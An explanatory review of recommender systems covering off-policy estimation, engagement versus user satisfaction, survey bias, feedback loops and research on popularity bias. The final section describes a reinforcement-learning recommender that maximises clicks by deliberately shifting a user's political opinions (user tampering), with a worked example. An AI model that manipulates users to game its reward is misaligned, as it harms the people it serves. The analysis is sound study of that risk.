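Chen and colleagues used estimated propensities to train a recommender, as well as to evaluate one. They adapted REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it. Without a correction, an item that the old systems showed 90 times gets nine times as many updates as one they showed 10 times, even if users liked both equally. The corrected update is

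$$\sum_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\,R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. An exact correction would also include the ratios for all later recommendations and for how often each policy reaches the state. Chen and colleagues dropped those terms because they make the updates too variable, and accepted a small bias in return.

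A neural network summarises the user's history as the state $s_t$. One output layer gives the new policy, and a second computes $\hat\mu$ by predicting which item the existing mixture of systems would choose. The second layer learns from every recommendation in the data, including those that users ignored. The researchers keep its training from changing the summary that both layers share.

For deterministic systems, they argue that if one system always picks video A in a given state and another always picks video B, the mixture behaves like a random choice. This holds only if, within that state, which system handled the visit is unrelated to how the user would respond. The network's inputs include the page, device and time, which should help. But if one of the other systems used information that the network lacks, that information could still be a confounder.

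YouTube also shows several videos at once. Chen and colleagues treat the page as $K$ independent draws from the policy. An item with probability $\pi$ then appears at least once with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$, so they multiply its update by the derivative of that expression, $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$. With ten draws, the multiplier is about 9.1 for an item with a 1 percent probability and 0.02 for one with a 50 percent probability. Once an item is likely to appear, the algorithm nearly stops promoting it, which leaves room for others. They assume that an item's expected reward does not depend on the rest of the page, which is doubtful if two videos are almost identical.

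In live experiments, the reported gains in viewing time were below one percent. Rawat points out that each improvement became part of the control for the next test, so the figures have different baselines. Gains of this size can still matter on a very large platform, and a randomised test measures them correctly regardless of confounding in the training data. The tests do not show whether the estimated propensities were right, because a policy can improve on the old one even if some confounding remains.

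### From single recommendations to whole sessions

Matveev and colleagues keep more of the weights that Chen and colleagues dropped. They trained a music retrieval model on a public dataset of five billion interactions. A like adds 1 to the reward, and listening adds up to 0.1, depending on how much of the track the user heard. They treat each run of consecutive recommended tracks as a session and train the model to increase the total discounted reward for the rest of the session. The weight for each recommendation is the product of the probability ratios for that track and up to nine later ones, capped at 0.5.

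The logged sessions earned an average of 0.586. The table compares three models that started from the same estimate of the logging policy.

| What the model learns to do | Weighted estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next recommended track | 1.31 | 0.605 |
| Predict the next track the user liked or finished | 1.33 | 0.618 |
| Increase the session's reward | 1.47 | 0.631 |

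The first model imitates the old recommendations, so its value should be fairly close to 0.586. The weighted estimate is more than twice as high, an error much larger than any difference between the models. Matveev and colleagues attribute such errors to the capped weights and the imperfect estimate of the logging policy.

The doubly robust estimates are more plausible, but they rely on a model of user feedback trained on the same platform's logs. As in the album example, the doubly robust correction cannot account for reasons missing from the listener's history. The advantage of using ten ratios instead of one is also small (0.631 compared with 0.625). Matveev and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is the lack of an online test, and they plan to compare their offline estimates with A/B tests on a short-video platform.

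### Checking the estimates against live results

It is hard to compare offline estimates with live results using public data. In 2018, Alexandre Gilotte and colleagues at Criteo examined how well several estimators correlated with the company's own A/B tests, but outsiders can't repeat such work without the company's records. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) describes suitable datasets as scarce.

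Jeunen used logs from the fashion website ZOZOTOWN, which had run two policies. The first chose items at random, and the second favoured items that had done well so far while still trying others. He estimated the second policy's value from the random policy's log and compared the estimate with the rewards the second policy had actually earned. For the men's clothing campaign, he combined three estimators according to their variances and correlations. The resulting confidence interval contained the true value and was 47 percent as wide as the best single estimator's. The direct method was visibly biased.

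These results are encouraging, but the first policy chose at random with known probabilities, so there was no confounding to correct. The comparison shows how precise the estimators are under good conditions. It does not provide an agreement rate for a log shaped by editors and several unknown programs.

Agreement rates also need a baseline. Suppose a company tests 100 changes, 20 of which help, and the offline estimates are right about whether a change helps in 70 cases. Predicting that no change will help would be right in 80 cases.

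### Randomising on purpose

A platform can avoid much of this uncertainty by randomising some recommendations and recording the probabilities, but this can take a lot of traffic. Suppose a service has a million visits a day and picks uniformly at random from 50 candidates in 1 percent of them. A new policy that chooses one candidate per visit will match the random pick in one of every 50 of those visits on average, which gives about 200 useful records a day. If the click rate is 5 percent, the standard error of the estimated click rate after a day is about 1.5 percentage points.

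To detect an improvement from 5.0 to 5.1 percent, the service might want a standard error of 0.05 points. That takes about 190,000 matching records, which would require 9.5 million randomised visits, or more than two and a half years at this rate. A live test could collect as many records for the new policy in one day with 19 percent of the traffic. But the service can reuse the random log for every later policy that chooses among the same candidates.

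Randomisation also reduces clicks. If users click on random picks 2 percent of the time instead of 5, randomising 1 percent of visits loses 0.6 percent of all clicks. This is about the size of the live gains at YouTube, so a platform could lose as many clicks collecting the data as it gains from one successful improvement.

Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform randomisation gives the best worst-case accuracy only if the designer knows nothing about either the target policy or the rewards. If both are known and the reward is 0 or 1, the most accurate IPS estimate comes from the logging policy

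$$\mu^*(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x]}}{\sum_{b}\pi(b\mid x)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Y(b)\mid x]}} .$$

In one of their examples, users stream one item 90 percent of the time when they see it and another item 10 percent of the time. The target policy shows the more popular item in only 10 percent of visits, but the best logging policy shows it in 25 percent. The formula implies that this logging policy produces 0.30 streams per visit, compared with 0.18 under the target policy, and needs about a quarter fewer records than logging with the target policy. However, if the target policy always makes the same choice in a given context, it is also the best logging policy.

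Designers usually have only rough predictions of the rewards. Using these predictions directly makes the estimate less precise, so Douglas and colleagues recommend moving them towards the average across items. If the platform expects to compare several policies, the log should cover all of them. A simpler option is to favour the items that the current model rates highly while giving the others some chance of appearing. One setting controls how strong this preference is, and in simulations a well-chosen setting came close to the accuracy of the best design.

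The same approach can help with editors' choices. A platform can hide an editor's pick from a random share of visitors and compare the two groups without knowing why the editor chose it.

Athey and colleagues propose a method that needs less information about probabilities. Suppose retrieval produces a list of candidates and the final stage draws one at random with unequal probabilities. For each visit, the platform records the item it showed, one candidate it could have shown instead, and the ratio of their probabilities. If the first was three times as likely as the second, the chances within that pair were 75 and 25 percent. A hidden factor may have influenced which candidates made the list, but the random draw decided which of the two the user saw. Weighted comparisons across many pairs can therefore show, for instance, whether profile photos with a smile lead to more bookings.

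The estimate includes the effects of everything that usually accompanies a smile in the items this algorithm selects, such as better lighting. It also applies only to the kinds of pairs the existing system produces, so it cannot give the value of a policy that would show items the retrieval model never selects.

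## What happens when the logged reward is not what users value?

Suppose a website shows two videos at random, 10,000 times each, and records every click. If asked, 30 percent of the people who clicked on video A would say it was worth watching, compared with 80 percent of those who clicked on video B.

| Video | Displays | Clicks | Valued visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 300 (3%) |
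| B | 10,000 | 600 (6%) | 480 (4.8%) |

The site chose between A and B at random, so there is no confounding, and inverse propensity scoring correctly estimates the two click rates. A policy that maximises clicks will therefore always show A, although B delivers more valued visits. More records, a sensitivity bound or an instrument would not solve this problem, because they only help to estimate the click rates, and those estimates are already correct.

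Platforms mostly log engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time and return visits. Teams often combine several of these signals into one reward, using weights that express a judgement about value. Matveev and colleagues, for example, describe their aim as long-term user satisfaction, but their reward counts one like as much as ten tracks played to the end. Suppose 5 percent of listeners like one track and hear half of it on average, while 2 percent like another and hear 90 percent of it. Counting a like as 1, the second track gets a slightly higher average reward (0.11 against 0.10). If a like were worth twenty full plays, the first would get the higher reward, and nobody can tell from the log which weight is right.

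### Why people click on things they do not value

People click on a video before they have seen it, so a click mainly measures the appeal of the title and picture. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe someone who crosses town in heavy traffic to a popular restaurant and then wishes they had gone to a nearby café. The log would count that visit as a success. Uğurel and Yabe also point to temptation, habits that persist when better options exist, and people settling for the first acceptable option because comparing is tiring.

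*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adult participants said they preferred high-quality news sources but showed no such preference in their engagement. The feeds they arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. However, stated preferences can also be inaccurate, because people may describe the reading habits they would like to have.

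### Two minds and one session length

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps or may have hoped someone would take them away.

In this model, each user has two decision makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all, and its preferences are assumed to be the user's real ones. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability $q$. It gains $\bar v$ per item on average while interested and nothing afterwards. With every item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

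With probability $p$, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and his co-authors call $p$ the moreishness of the content. A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, until system 2 has had enough. In the second, system 1 keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items. This gives

$$\text{session length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{net benefit}=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

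If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 keeps the user away, so both quantities are zero. With $W=1$ and $\bar v=1.5$, the rounded results are as follows.

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| Moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.1 |
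| Too moreish | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 cannot tell from this whether users are better or worse off. A randomised test of session length would not show this either, nor would a well-meaning outsider's browser plug-in that reorders a feed according to what people click. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, engagement rises steadily until users suddenly quit, which the paper calls going "cold turkey".

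Moreishness is not always bad, because content that appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2. Suppose $\bar v$ rises with $p$, as $1.5+0.5p$, and $q$ stays at 0.90. The user's net benefit is highest, at 6.5, when $p=0.55$ and sessions last about 11 items. Session length peaks at 19.5 items when $p=0.905$, where the net benefit is zero. Increasing engagement therefore raises the user's net benefit until $p$ reaches 0.55 and reduces it after that.

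The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it misreads their behaviour, so better incentives alone would not solve the problem. The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. It also assumes that users know roughly how much they gain from an average visit, and that system 2 controls the decision to visit. The second assumption makes return visits some evidence of what users value, because people come back only if they expect a visit to be worthwhile, but it doesn't hold for anyone who opens an app out of habit.

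### Asking Twitter users about their tweets

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm selected with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

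Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.022), but rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower (p = 0.005). The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel angrier, sadder, more anxious and happier.

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. For political tweets, time spent therefore conflicts with stated preference. The two agree for tweets as a whole, but the preference is so slight that it hardly justifies using time as a measure of value.

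The researchers also ranked each person's tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The resulting timelines were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets hostile to that side stayed about the same. Each timeline came from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might get a different result. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

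### Experiments that changed the feed

Unlike an audit, which compares posts, an experiment can measure how using a different feed for weeks affects people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. They ran the study without X's involvement, with a main sample of 4,965 people.

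Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.25). Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval that just included zero. Neither change had a significant effect on well-being. The additional time may have been worth about as much as whatever it replaced. But life satisfaction depends on so many other things that a modest benefit or harm from a feed could easily go undetected.

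The loss of engagement was larger on Meta's platforms. *Bonsai* (2025) cites experiments from 2020 in which partly chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. Ranking therefore strongly affects how long people stay, but in the model above, users who spend less time could be either better or worse off.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. The study had 9,386 participants, and a browser extension changed the feeds of all but a control group for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Some rankings promoted constructive posts, and others added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Averaged over all five rankings, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

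The increase on X suggests that its default ranking was not maximising time spent on desktop computers, the only place where the extension worked. The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 standard deviations. They also made reported experiences of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, and had no detectable effect on well-being. Most of the decline in experience came from the rankings that added news or challenged political stereotypes. A ranking that benefits society can therefore make a feed less pleasant to read, so a social goal, like engagement, may not match what users value.

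One recent experiment is harder to interpret. A short-video platform boosted clips between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent, and that use stayed higher for weeks afterwards. In their explanation, the campaign revealed that some users wanted more celebrity content than the recommender had been giving them. (How the system learned from those responses belongs to the next section.)

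The result was described as a better match between content and users, but the platform had started the campaign because it considered late-night use unhealthy. The usage data are consistent with both a better match and unhealthy use. Choosing between these explanations would require asking the viewers, perhaps the next morning.

### What users gain from personalisation

Personalised ranking can still benefit users. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and co-authors that compared personalised rankings with a bestseller list that was the same for everyone. Personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what it costs, although some consumers gained much more than others.

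Economists usually infer consumer surplus from what people choose, which assumes that choices reflect preferences. That assumption is more plausible when someone compares products and spends money than when a video starts playing automatically. Both kinds of evidence may therefore be right, because rankings can help people find a sofa and also keep them watching videos for longer than they would like.

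### Adding satisfaction to the ranking

A platform can ask a sample of users whether an item was worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and apply the model to items that nobody has rated. In the two-video example, the platform multiplies each video's click rate by the predicted share of its viewers who are satisfied. This gives 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 for A and 0.06 × 0.80 = 0.048 for B, so the platform now ranks B first.

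*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes EASQ, a model that learns from questionnaires inside a short-video app. In a seven-day randomised test, EASQ increased reported satisfaction and time spent, and reduced reported dissatisfaction. This suggests that a platform can sometimes improve satisfaction without giving up engagement. However, the satisfaction measure came from the same kind of questionnaire that the model had learned from, so the test would not reveal a fault in the questionnaire.

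*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) adds a correction for bias in satisfaction labels to EASQ and to another ranking model. Its developers tested each version for seven days on 5 percent of an app's main feed. Retention, viewing time, likes, follows and comments all improved, and the paper concludes that the method serves "true user satisfaction". But these are all measures of engagement, and they would also have improved if the correction had made the feed more habit-forming without satisfying users more.

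Users can also describe the feed they want. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that prompts people to reflect on their preferences while they scroll. Content that participants had asked to see more of made up 49 percent of their feeds and 59 percent of their watch time, compared with 20 and 21 percent in a comparison group. The groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw. Participants also gave higher ratings for time well spent, but that difference was not significant, so the tool clearly changed the feed but has not yet been shown to make people better off.

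### Who answers the questionnaire

Surveys bring back the selection problem that showing the two videos at random had removed. A platform can choose at random who sees a questionnaire, but users decide whether to answer it. For example, 20 percent of satisfied viewers might answer but only 5 percent of dissatisfied ones, because most of the dissatisfied viewers have already closed the video.

| Video | Satisfied, answered | Dissatisfied, answered | Apparent satisfaction | Click rate × apparent satisfaction |
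|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 63% | 6.3% |
| B | 96 of 480 | 6 of 120 | 94% | 5.6% |

The platform would again rank A first, now with survey evidence to support the choice. People's chance of answering the survey depends on what they would say, as with film ratings that people chose to give, so weighting by recorded variables such as age may not remove the error.

Only 95 of A's 1,000 viewers answered, so without assumptions about the others, the share who were satisfied could be from 6 to 96.5 percent. Offering a random sample of viewers payment to answer could narrow this range. If 80 percent of that sample answered and 35 percent of those who answered were satisfied, the share would lie between 28 and 48 percent, provided the payment did not change what people said.

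*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes the use of surveys in POPROX, a news recommender that researchers use for experiments. Surveys are particularly useful for readers who rarely click and so leave little other evidence. The team was still investigating whether it needed to pay active readers to get more of them to answer surveys.

### Rewards built from later behaviour at Pinterest

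Platforms can record return visits for all users, including those who ignore surveys. But return visits come late, and many recommendations precede each one, so platforms look for earlier behaviour that predicts whether users will return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called pins.

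The analysis began with users who had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before a given day. About 4 percent of them were active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after it. A model predicted this change from what users did on that day. Given one user who made this change and one who did not, it ranked the first higher 65 to 70 percent of the time, which was enough for choosing signals to test.

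Some of the results depended on how the team measured behaviour. When they ranked each day's activity against the user's own history, clicks on pins predicted a later increase in visits. When they instead divided clicks by the number of pins the user had seen, and compared the result with the user's recent norm, more clicking predicted fewer later visits. Light browsing across many topics also went from a positive to a negative predictor. Saving pins and following one pin to related ones predicted more visits under both measures.

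From these results the team built three kinds of reward. The first gives a recommendation credit for what the user does later in the session:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-1}r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the value of the $i$-th later action, such as a save or download, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a value of 1 for each action, a save at the first step and a download at the third earn 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The second reward is negative and penalises pins that users open and close almost at once. The third favours pins that draw users into a subject unlike their established interests.

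### Users who would have come back anyway

Using return visits as a reward can reintroduce confounding. Suppose devoted users have an 80 percent chance of returning next week and occasional users have a 20 percent chance. Item C doesn't change these chances, while item D raises both by 5 percentage points. If the recommender has mostly shown C to devoted users, C can have a higher return rate than D in the logs, even though only D makes users more likely to return.

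| Item | Devoted viewers | Occasional viewers | Viewers who return | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 900 | 100 | 740 of 1,000 | none |
| D | 300 | 700 | 430 of 1,000 | +5 points |

A model trained on returns would give C by far the highest score. Knowing which users are devoted would solve the problem here, and Pinterest partly accounts for devotion by comparing each user with her own past. But this comparison cannot account for temporary causes. Someone who has just decided to replace her kitchen will save more pins than usual today and keep coming back until she has chosen the tiles. Her saves then appear to cause her return, although the renovation causes both.

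Wang and colleagues found the same kind of association between longer sessions and quicker returns, and described this evidence as "observational rather than causal". They used it only to choose rewards, which they then tested in randomised experiments that this confounding does not affect.

Each home-feed experiment ran on 1.5 percent of traffic for three to four weeks. Rewarding later downloads and screenshots raised the number of "successful sessions" by 0.36 percent, time in the app by 0.10 percent and weekly active users by 0.1 percent. The reward for new subjects raised successful sessions by 0.1 percent and the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18 percent.

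The team first applied the penalty for quickly closed pins to any pin that a user closed within one second without taking further action. Home-feed results improved, but over a longer period retention declined among "non-core" users, broadly those who visit less often. Pins that these users kept open for as little as half a second often led to further activity, so the penalty had counted useful visits as failures. The team then lowered the limit to half a second for these users and kept it at one second for the rest. Successful sessions rose by 0.16 percent and time in the app by 0.35 percent, retention trended upward for both groups, and users hid or reported fewer pins.

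The fall in hidden and reported pins is the closest these experiments come to measuring what users value. A session counts as successful if the user takes at least one action, such as searching or opening a pin, so every click on video A would have counted as a success. The results support Pinterest's claim that the new rewards increase engagement over a month, but they don't show whether users thought the additional time was well spent.

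### What platforms report and what outsiders have checked

| Source | Who ran the test | Duration | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Outside researchers | One survey per wave | Ratings of individual tweets |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Outside researchers | Seven weeks | Engagement, attitudes, well-being |
| Stray and colleagues | Outside researchers | Six months | Active time, experience, attitudes, well-being |
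| *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* | The model's developers | Seven days | Questionnaire answers and engagement |
| *Uncertainty as Remedy* | The model's developers | Seven days | Engagement |
| Wang and colleagues | Pinterest | Three to four weeks | Engagement, hides and reports |

The platforms' randomised tests are large enough to detect changes of a tenth of a percent, which no outside team could do, but they are short. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and Pinterest's first penalty looked good until the team measured for longer. Seven days of higher satisfaction may therefore partly reflect novelty. Pinterest also presents only statistically significant results and evaluates its rewards only on its own data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis or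 count the rewards that failed.

Outside researchers ask users more directly but have less control. They depend on volunteers, and browser extensions cannot change the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues could use 9,386 of their 17,095 installations, because the other users removed the extension within a week or completed no survey. None of the three outside teams tested a live feed trained on users' satisfaction. The closest equivalent was the re-sorted Twitter timeline, which contained tweets that each person had already rated.

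A platform could supply much of the missing evidence from tests it already runs. It would need to survey a random sample of users in both test groups after three months, pay them enough that most reply, and publish the response rates with the answers.

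## What happens when a deployed recommender changes its users and its data?

An off-policy estimate depends on the users, items and tastes in the log. All of these can change once the new policy is running, and reweighting can correct for only some of the changes.

The mix of users or items may change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. Suppose teenagers make 20 percent of the logged visits and click on a video 10 percent of the time, while adults click on it 4 percent of the time. The average click rate is 5.2 percent. During the school holidays, teenagers make half of the visits. Weighting each teenager's record by 2.5 and each adult's by 0.625 gives the correct new rate, 7 percent. This works if the log includes age and teenagers respond to the video as they did before. Reweighting cannot help with a video uploaded after the log ends.

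The new policy may also put users in situations that were rare in the log. If the old recommender picked a documentary one time in five, at random, only one session in 3,125 starts with five documentaries in a row. Reweighting can estimate how viewers would respond to a policy that always picks documentaries, but only from those few sessions, and the log has none if the old system had a rule against repetition.

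Finally, the policy may change what users want and what creators make. If a platform promotes documentaries to everyone for a year, some viewers may come to like them, others may tire of them, and film-makers will probably produce more. We could learn something about tastes from a long log if a few users saw that many documentaries. But creators were responding to the old policy throughout the log, so we cannot estimate how they would respond to the new one by reweighting the log.

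### A loop with two videos

Suppose a service shows videos A and B 500 times each, and each video has a true click rate of 10 percent. By chance, A gets 55 clicks and B gets 45. The service divides the next 1,000 displays in proportion to the square of each video's clicks, which favours the leader, so A gets 55²/(55² + 45²), or 60 percent, of them. If both videos are clicked at exactly their true rate from then on, the next rounds go as follows.

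| Round | Displays of A | Displays of B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 599 | 401 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 691 | 309 | 69 | 31 |
| 4 | 833 | 167 | 83 | 17 |
| 5 | 961 | 39 | 96 | 4 |
| 6 | 998 | 2 | 100 | 0 |

Video A takes over even though people like both videos equally. Even if B's true click rate were 12 percent, the same early lead would let A take over, but more slowly.

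The result depends on how strongly displays respond to clicks. If the service divided displays in proportion to clicks, A's lead would stay at 55 to 45 on average, and if B's click rate were 12 percent, B would get more clicks than A by round 3. Chance would still eventually eliminate one of two equally good videos, after about 150 rounds on average.

The service could avoid the error by dividing clicks by displays, which is a simple form of inverse propensity weighting. From round 2 onwards, this gives 10 percent for both videos. But this works only while the service keeps showing B, and its two displays in round 6 are too few to measure a click rate.

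### Simulated users become more alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this kind of loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user chose one item based on how much they expected to like it and how high it ranked in their list. Four recommenders learned from these choices. One ranked items by overall popularity, one matched item attributes to users, one used friends' choices, and one used matrix factorisation. For comparison, a fifth recommended items at random, and an ideal sixth had access to each user's true tastes.

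They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both chose by the number either chose. Two users who each chose ten items, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. The choices of people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so they compared each score with the score under ideal recommendations.

When the recommenders trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly too alike, then their similarity returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders retrained after every round, the excess similarity kept growing without a corresponding increase in how much users liked their items. Users who did worst relative to the ideal recommender generally made choices too similar to their nearest neighbour's. A preliminary test suggested that weighting the records could reduce the excess similarity and give users items they liked more.

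In the simulation, an item's rank strongly affects whether a user chooses it. An item in tenth place counts only 16 percent as much as one in first place, so a user would have to like it more than six times as much to choose it instead. Chaney and colleagues report that other settings led to the same conclusions. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a general tool for such simulations, repeated the experiment with 400 runs per recommender instead of ten and found a similar pattern.

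A further experiment in *T-RECS* let creators shift their output towards whichever of their own items users had chosen. Each creator's output became narrower, most of all when recommendations were based on popularity or friends' choices. It also narrowed when recommendations were random, so creators' responses to their audiences were enough to cause some narrowing. The catalogue as a whole may still stay varied, because creators can each specialise without becoming more like one another.

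### When interests settle and when they run away

Tastes may also respond to recommendations. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a user's interest in an item, $m_t$, as changing each time the item appears. In the simplest version,

$$m_{t+1}=(1+k)\,m_t+b .$$

With $k=0.1$ and $b=0$, each showing amplifies interest, so an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and keeps growing without limit. With $k=-0.1$ and $b=0.1$, each showing pulls interest back, as boredom might, so an interest of 3 falls to 1.7 after ten showings and eventually settles at 1.

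Jiang and colleagues prove a similar result for random changes in interest. Interest in an item that keeps appearing will grow or fall without limit if each change is limited in size and if interest, once extreme enough, moves further in the same direction by at least some fixed amount on average.

When those conditions hold, the recommender affects only how fast users' interests become extreme. In their simulation, this happened faster when recommenders were given the user's exact interests than when they had to learn them by trying items, and it was slowest with random recommendations. A more accurate model can therefore make the problem worse. Exploration usually slows the change, but it can also speed it up by finding the items that reinforce interest most. A steady supply of new items can prevent the change, because the system can then limit how often any one item appears.

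(Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every simulated item runs away. Under their update rule, this is true only of the items for which a click raises interest, about half of them. For the others a click lowers interest, which therefore settles.)

The model has one user, whose interest in each item is independent of their interest in the others. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticises this setup because recommenders normally use connections between items and between users. It also describes an approach by Kalimeris and co-authors that looks for a stable point at which recommendations no longer change preferences.

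### How caution favours popular items

Offline reinforcement learning penalises actions that rarely appear in the log, which in a recommender usually means unpopular items. Suppose viewers finished a popular video in 60 percent of 10,000 displays, and a niche video in 65 percent of 100 displays. A learner that subtracts two standard errors from each rate scores the popular video at 0.59 and the niche one at 0.55, so it recommends the popular video. The next log then contains more data on the popular video and none on the niche one, so the niche video's score stays at 0.55 and the learner never recommends it.

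In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that such repetition matters to users. They measured repetition by dividing the number of videos each person watched in a day by the number of different categories, and did the same for songs and artists in a music log. In nearly all groups of similarly active users, people with more repetitive days were less likely to return the next day. This evidence is observational, and someone already losing interest in an app may explore fewer subjects before leaving.

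Their method, DORL, keeps the penalty for uncertainty but adds a term to the reward that depends on how varied the old recommendations were in the same state:

$$P_E(s)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the logging policy was from choosing all items equally often. With two kinds of item, $P_E$ is 0 if the logging policy showed them equally often and about −0.49 if it showed one kind 95 percent of the time. The learner therefore loses reward when its recommendations lead to states where the logging policy offered little variety.

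In *Reward Balancing Revisited*, Shu, Sha and colleagues (2025) compared DORL with other methods, including their own R3S. R3S uses a different model of user responses and adds a second variety term, based on randomly chosen points in the user's history. MOPO is the pessimistic method that DORL builds on, and UCB is an optimistic method that favours uncertain items. The table shows total reward per simulated session on three datasets.

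| Method | Coat (shopping) | Yahoo (music) | KuaiRand (short videos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 73.7 | 66.8 | 1.7 |
| BCQ | 68.8 | 61.7 | 0.9 |
| CQL | 69.0 | 62.3 | 2.0 |
| MOPO | 71.2 | 65.5 | 10.9 |
| DORL | 71.4 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| ROLeR, a later method | 76.2 | 68.4 | 13.5 |
| R3S | 78.2 | 69.2 | 14.1 |

DORL improves only slightly on MOPO, and the optimistic method beats DORL on two of the three datasets. On KuaiRand, R3S's lead over ROLeR is smaller than the spread of R3S's own results. Removing the variety terms from R3S lowered its KuaiRand score to 11.3, so they seem to help there. But that test used no live users, and its sessions appear to end sooner when recommendations come from overlapping categories, which means the test itself rewards variety.

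### Making users easier to satisfy

A recommender that maximises clicks over a long period can get more of them by changing the user. Suppose a left-leaning user clicks on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of right-wing ones, and the recommender will show her 30 posts. Showing only left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average. If seeing eight right-wing posts would annoy her enough to make her click on 75 percent of left-wing posts afterwards, showing those eight first would get an average of 0.8 + 22 × 0.75, or 17.3 clicks. A learner that maximises only the next click would never do this, and with ten posts left, it would get fewer clicks than showing only left-wing posts.

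*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) expresses the argument as a causal diagram. One arrow runs from a recommendation to the user's unrecorded opinions, and another runs from those opinions to later clicks, which determine the reward. If the system can get more reward by shifting opinions, a sufficiently capable learner may discover how. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that an algorithm exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Applying this definition directly requires comparing the policy with one learned without that effect, which is possible only in simulation.

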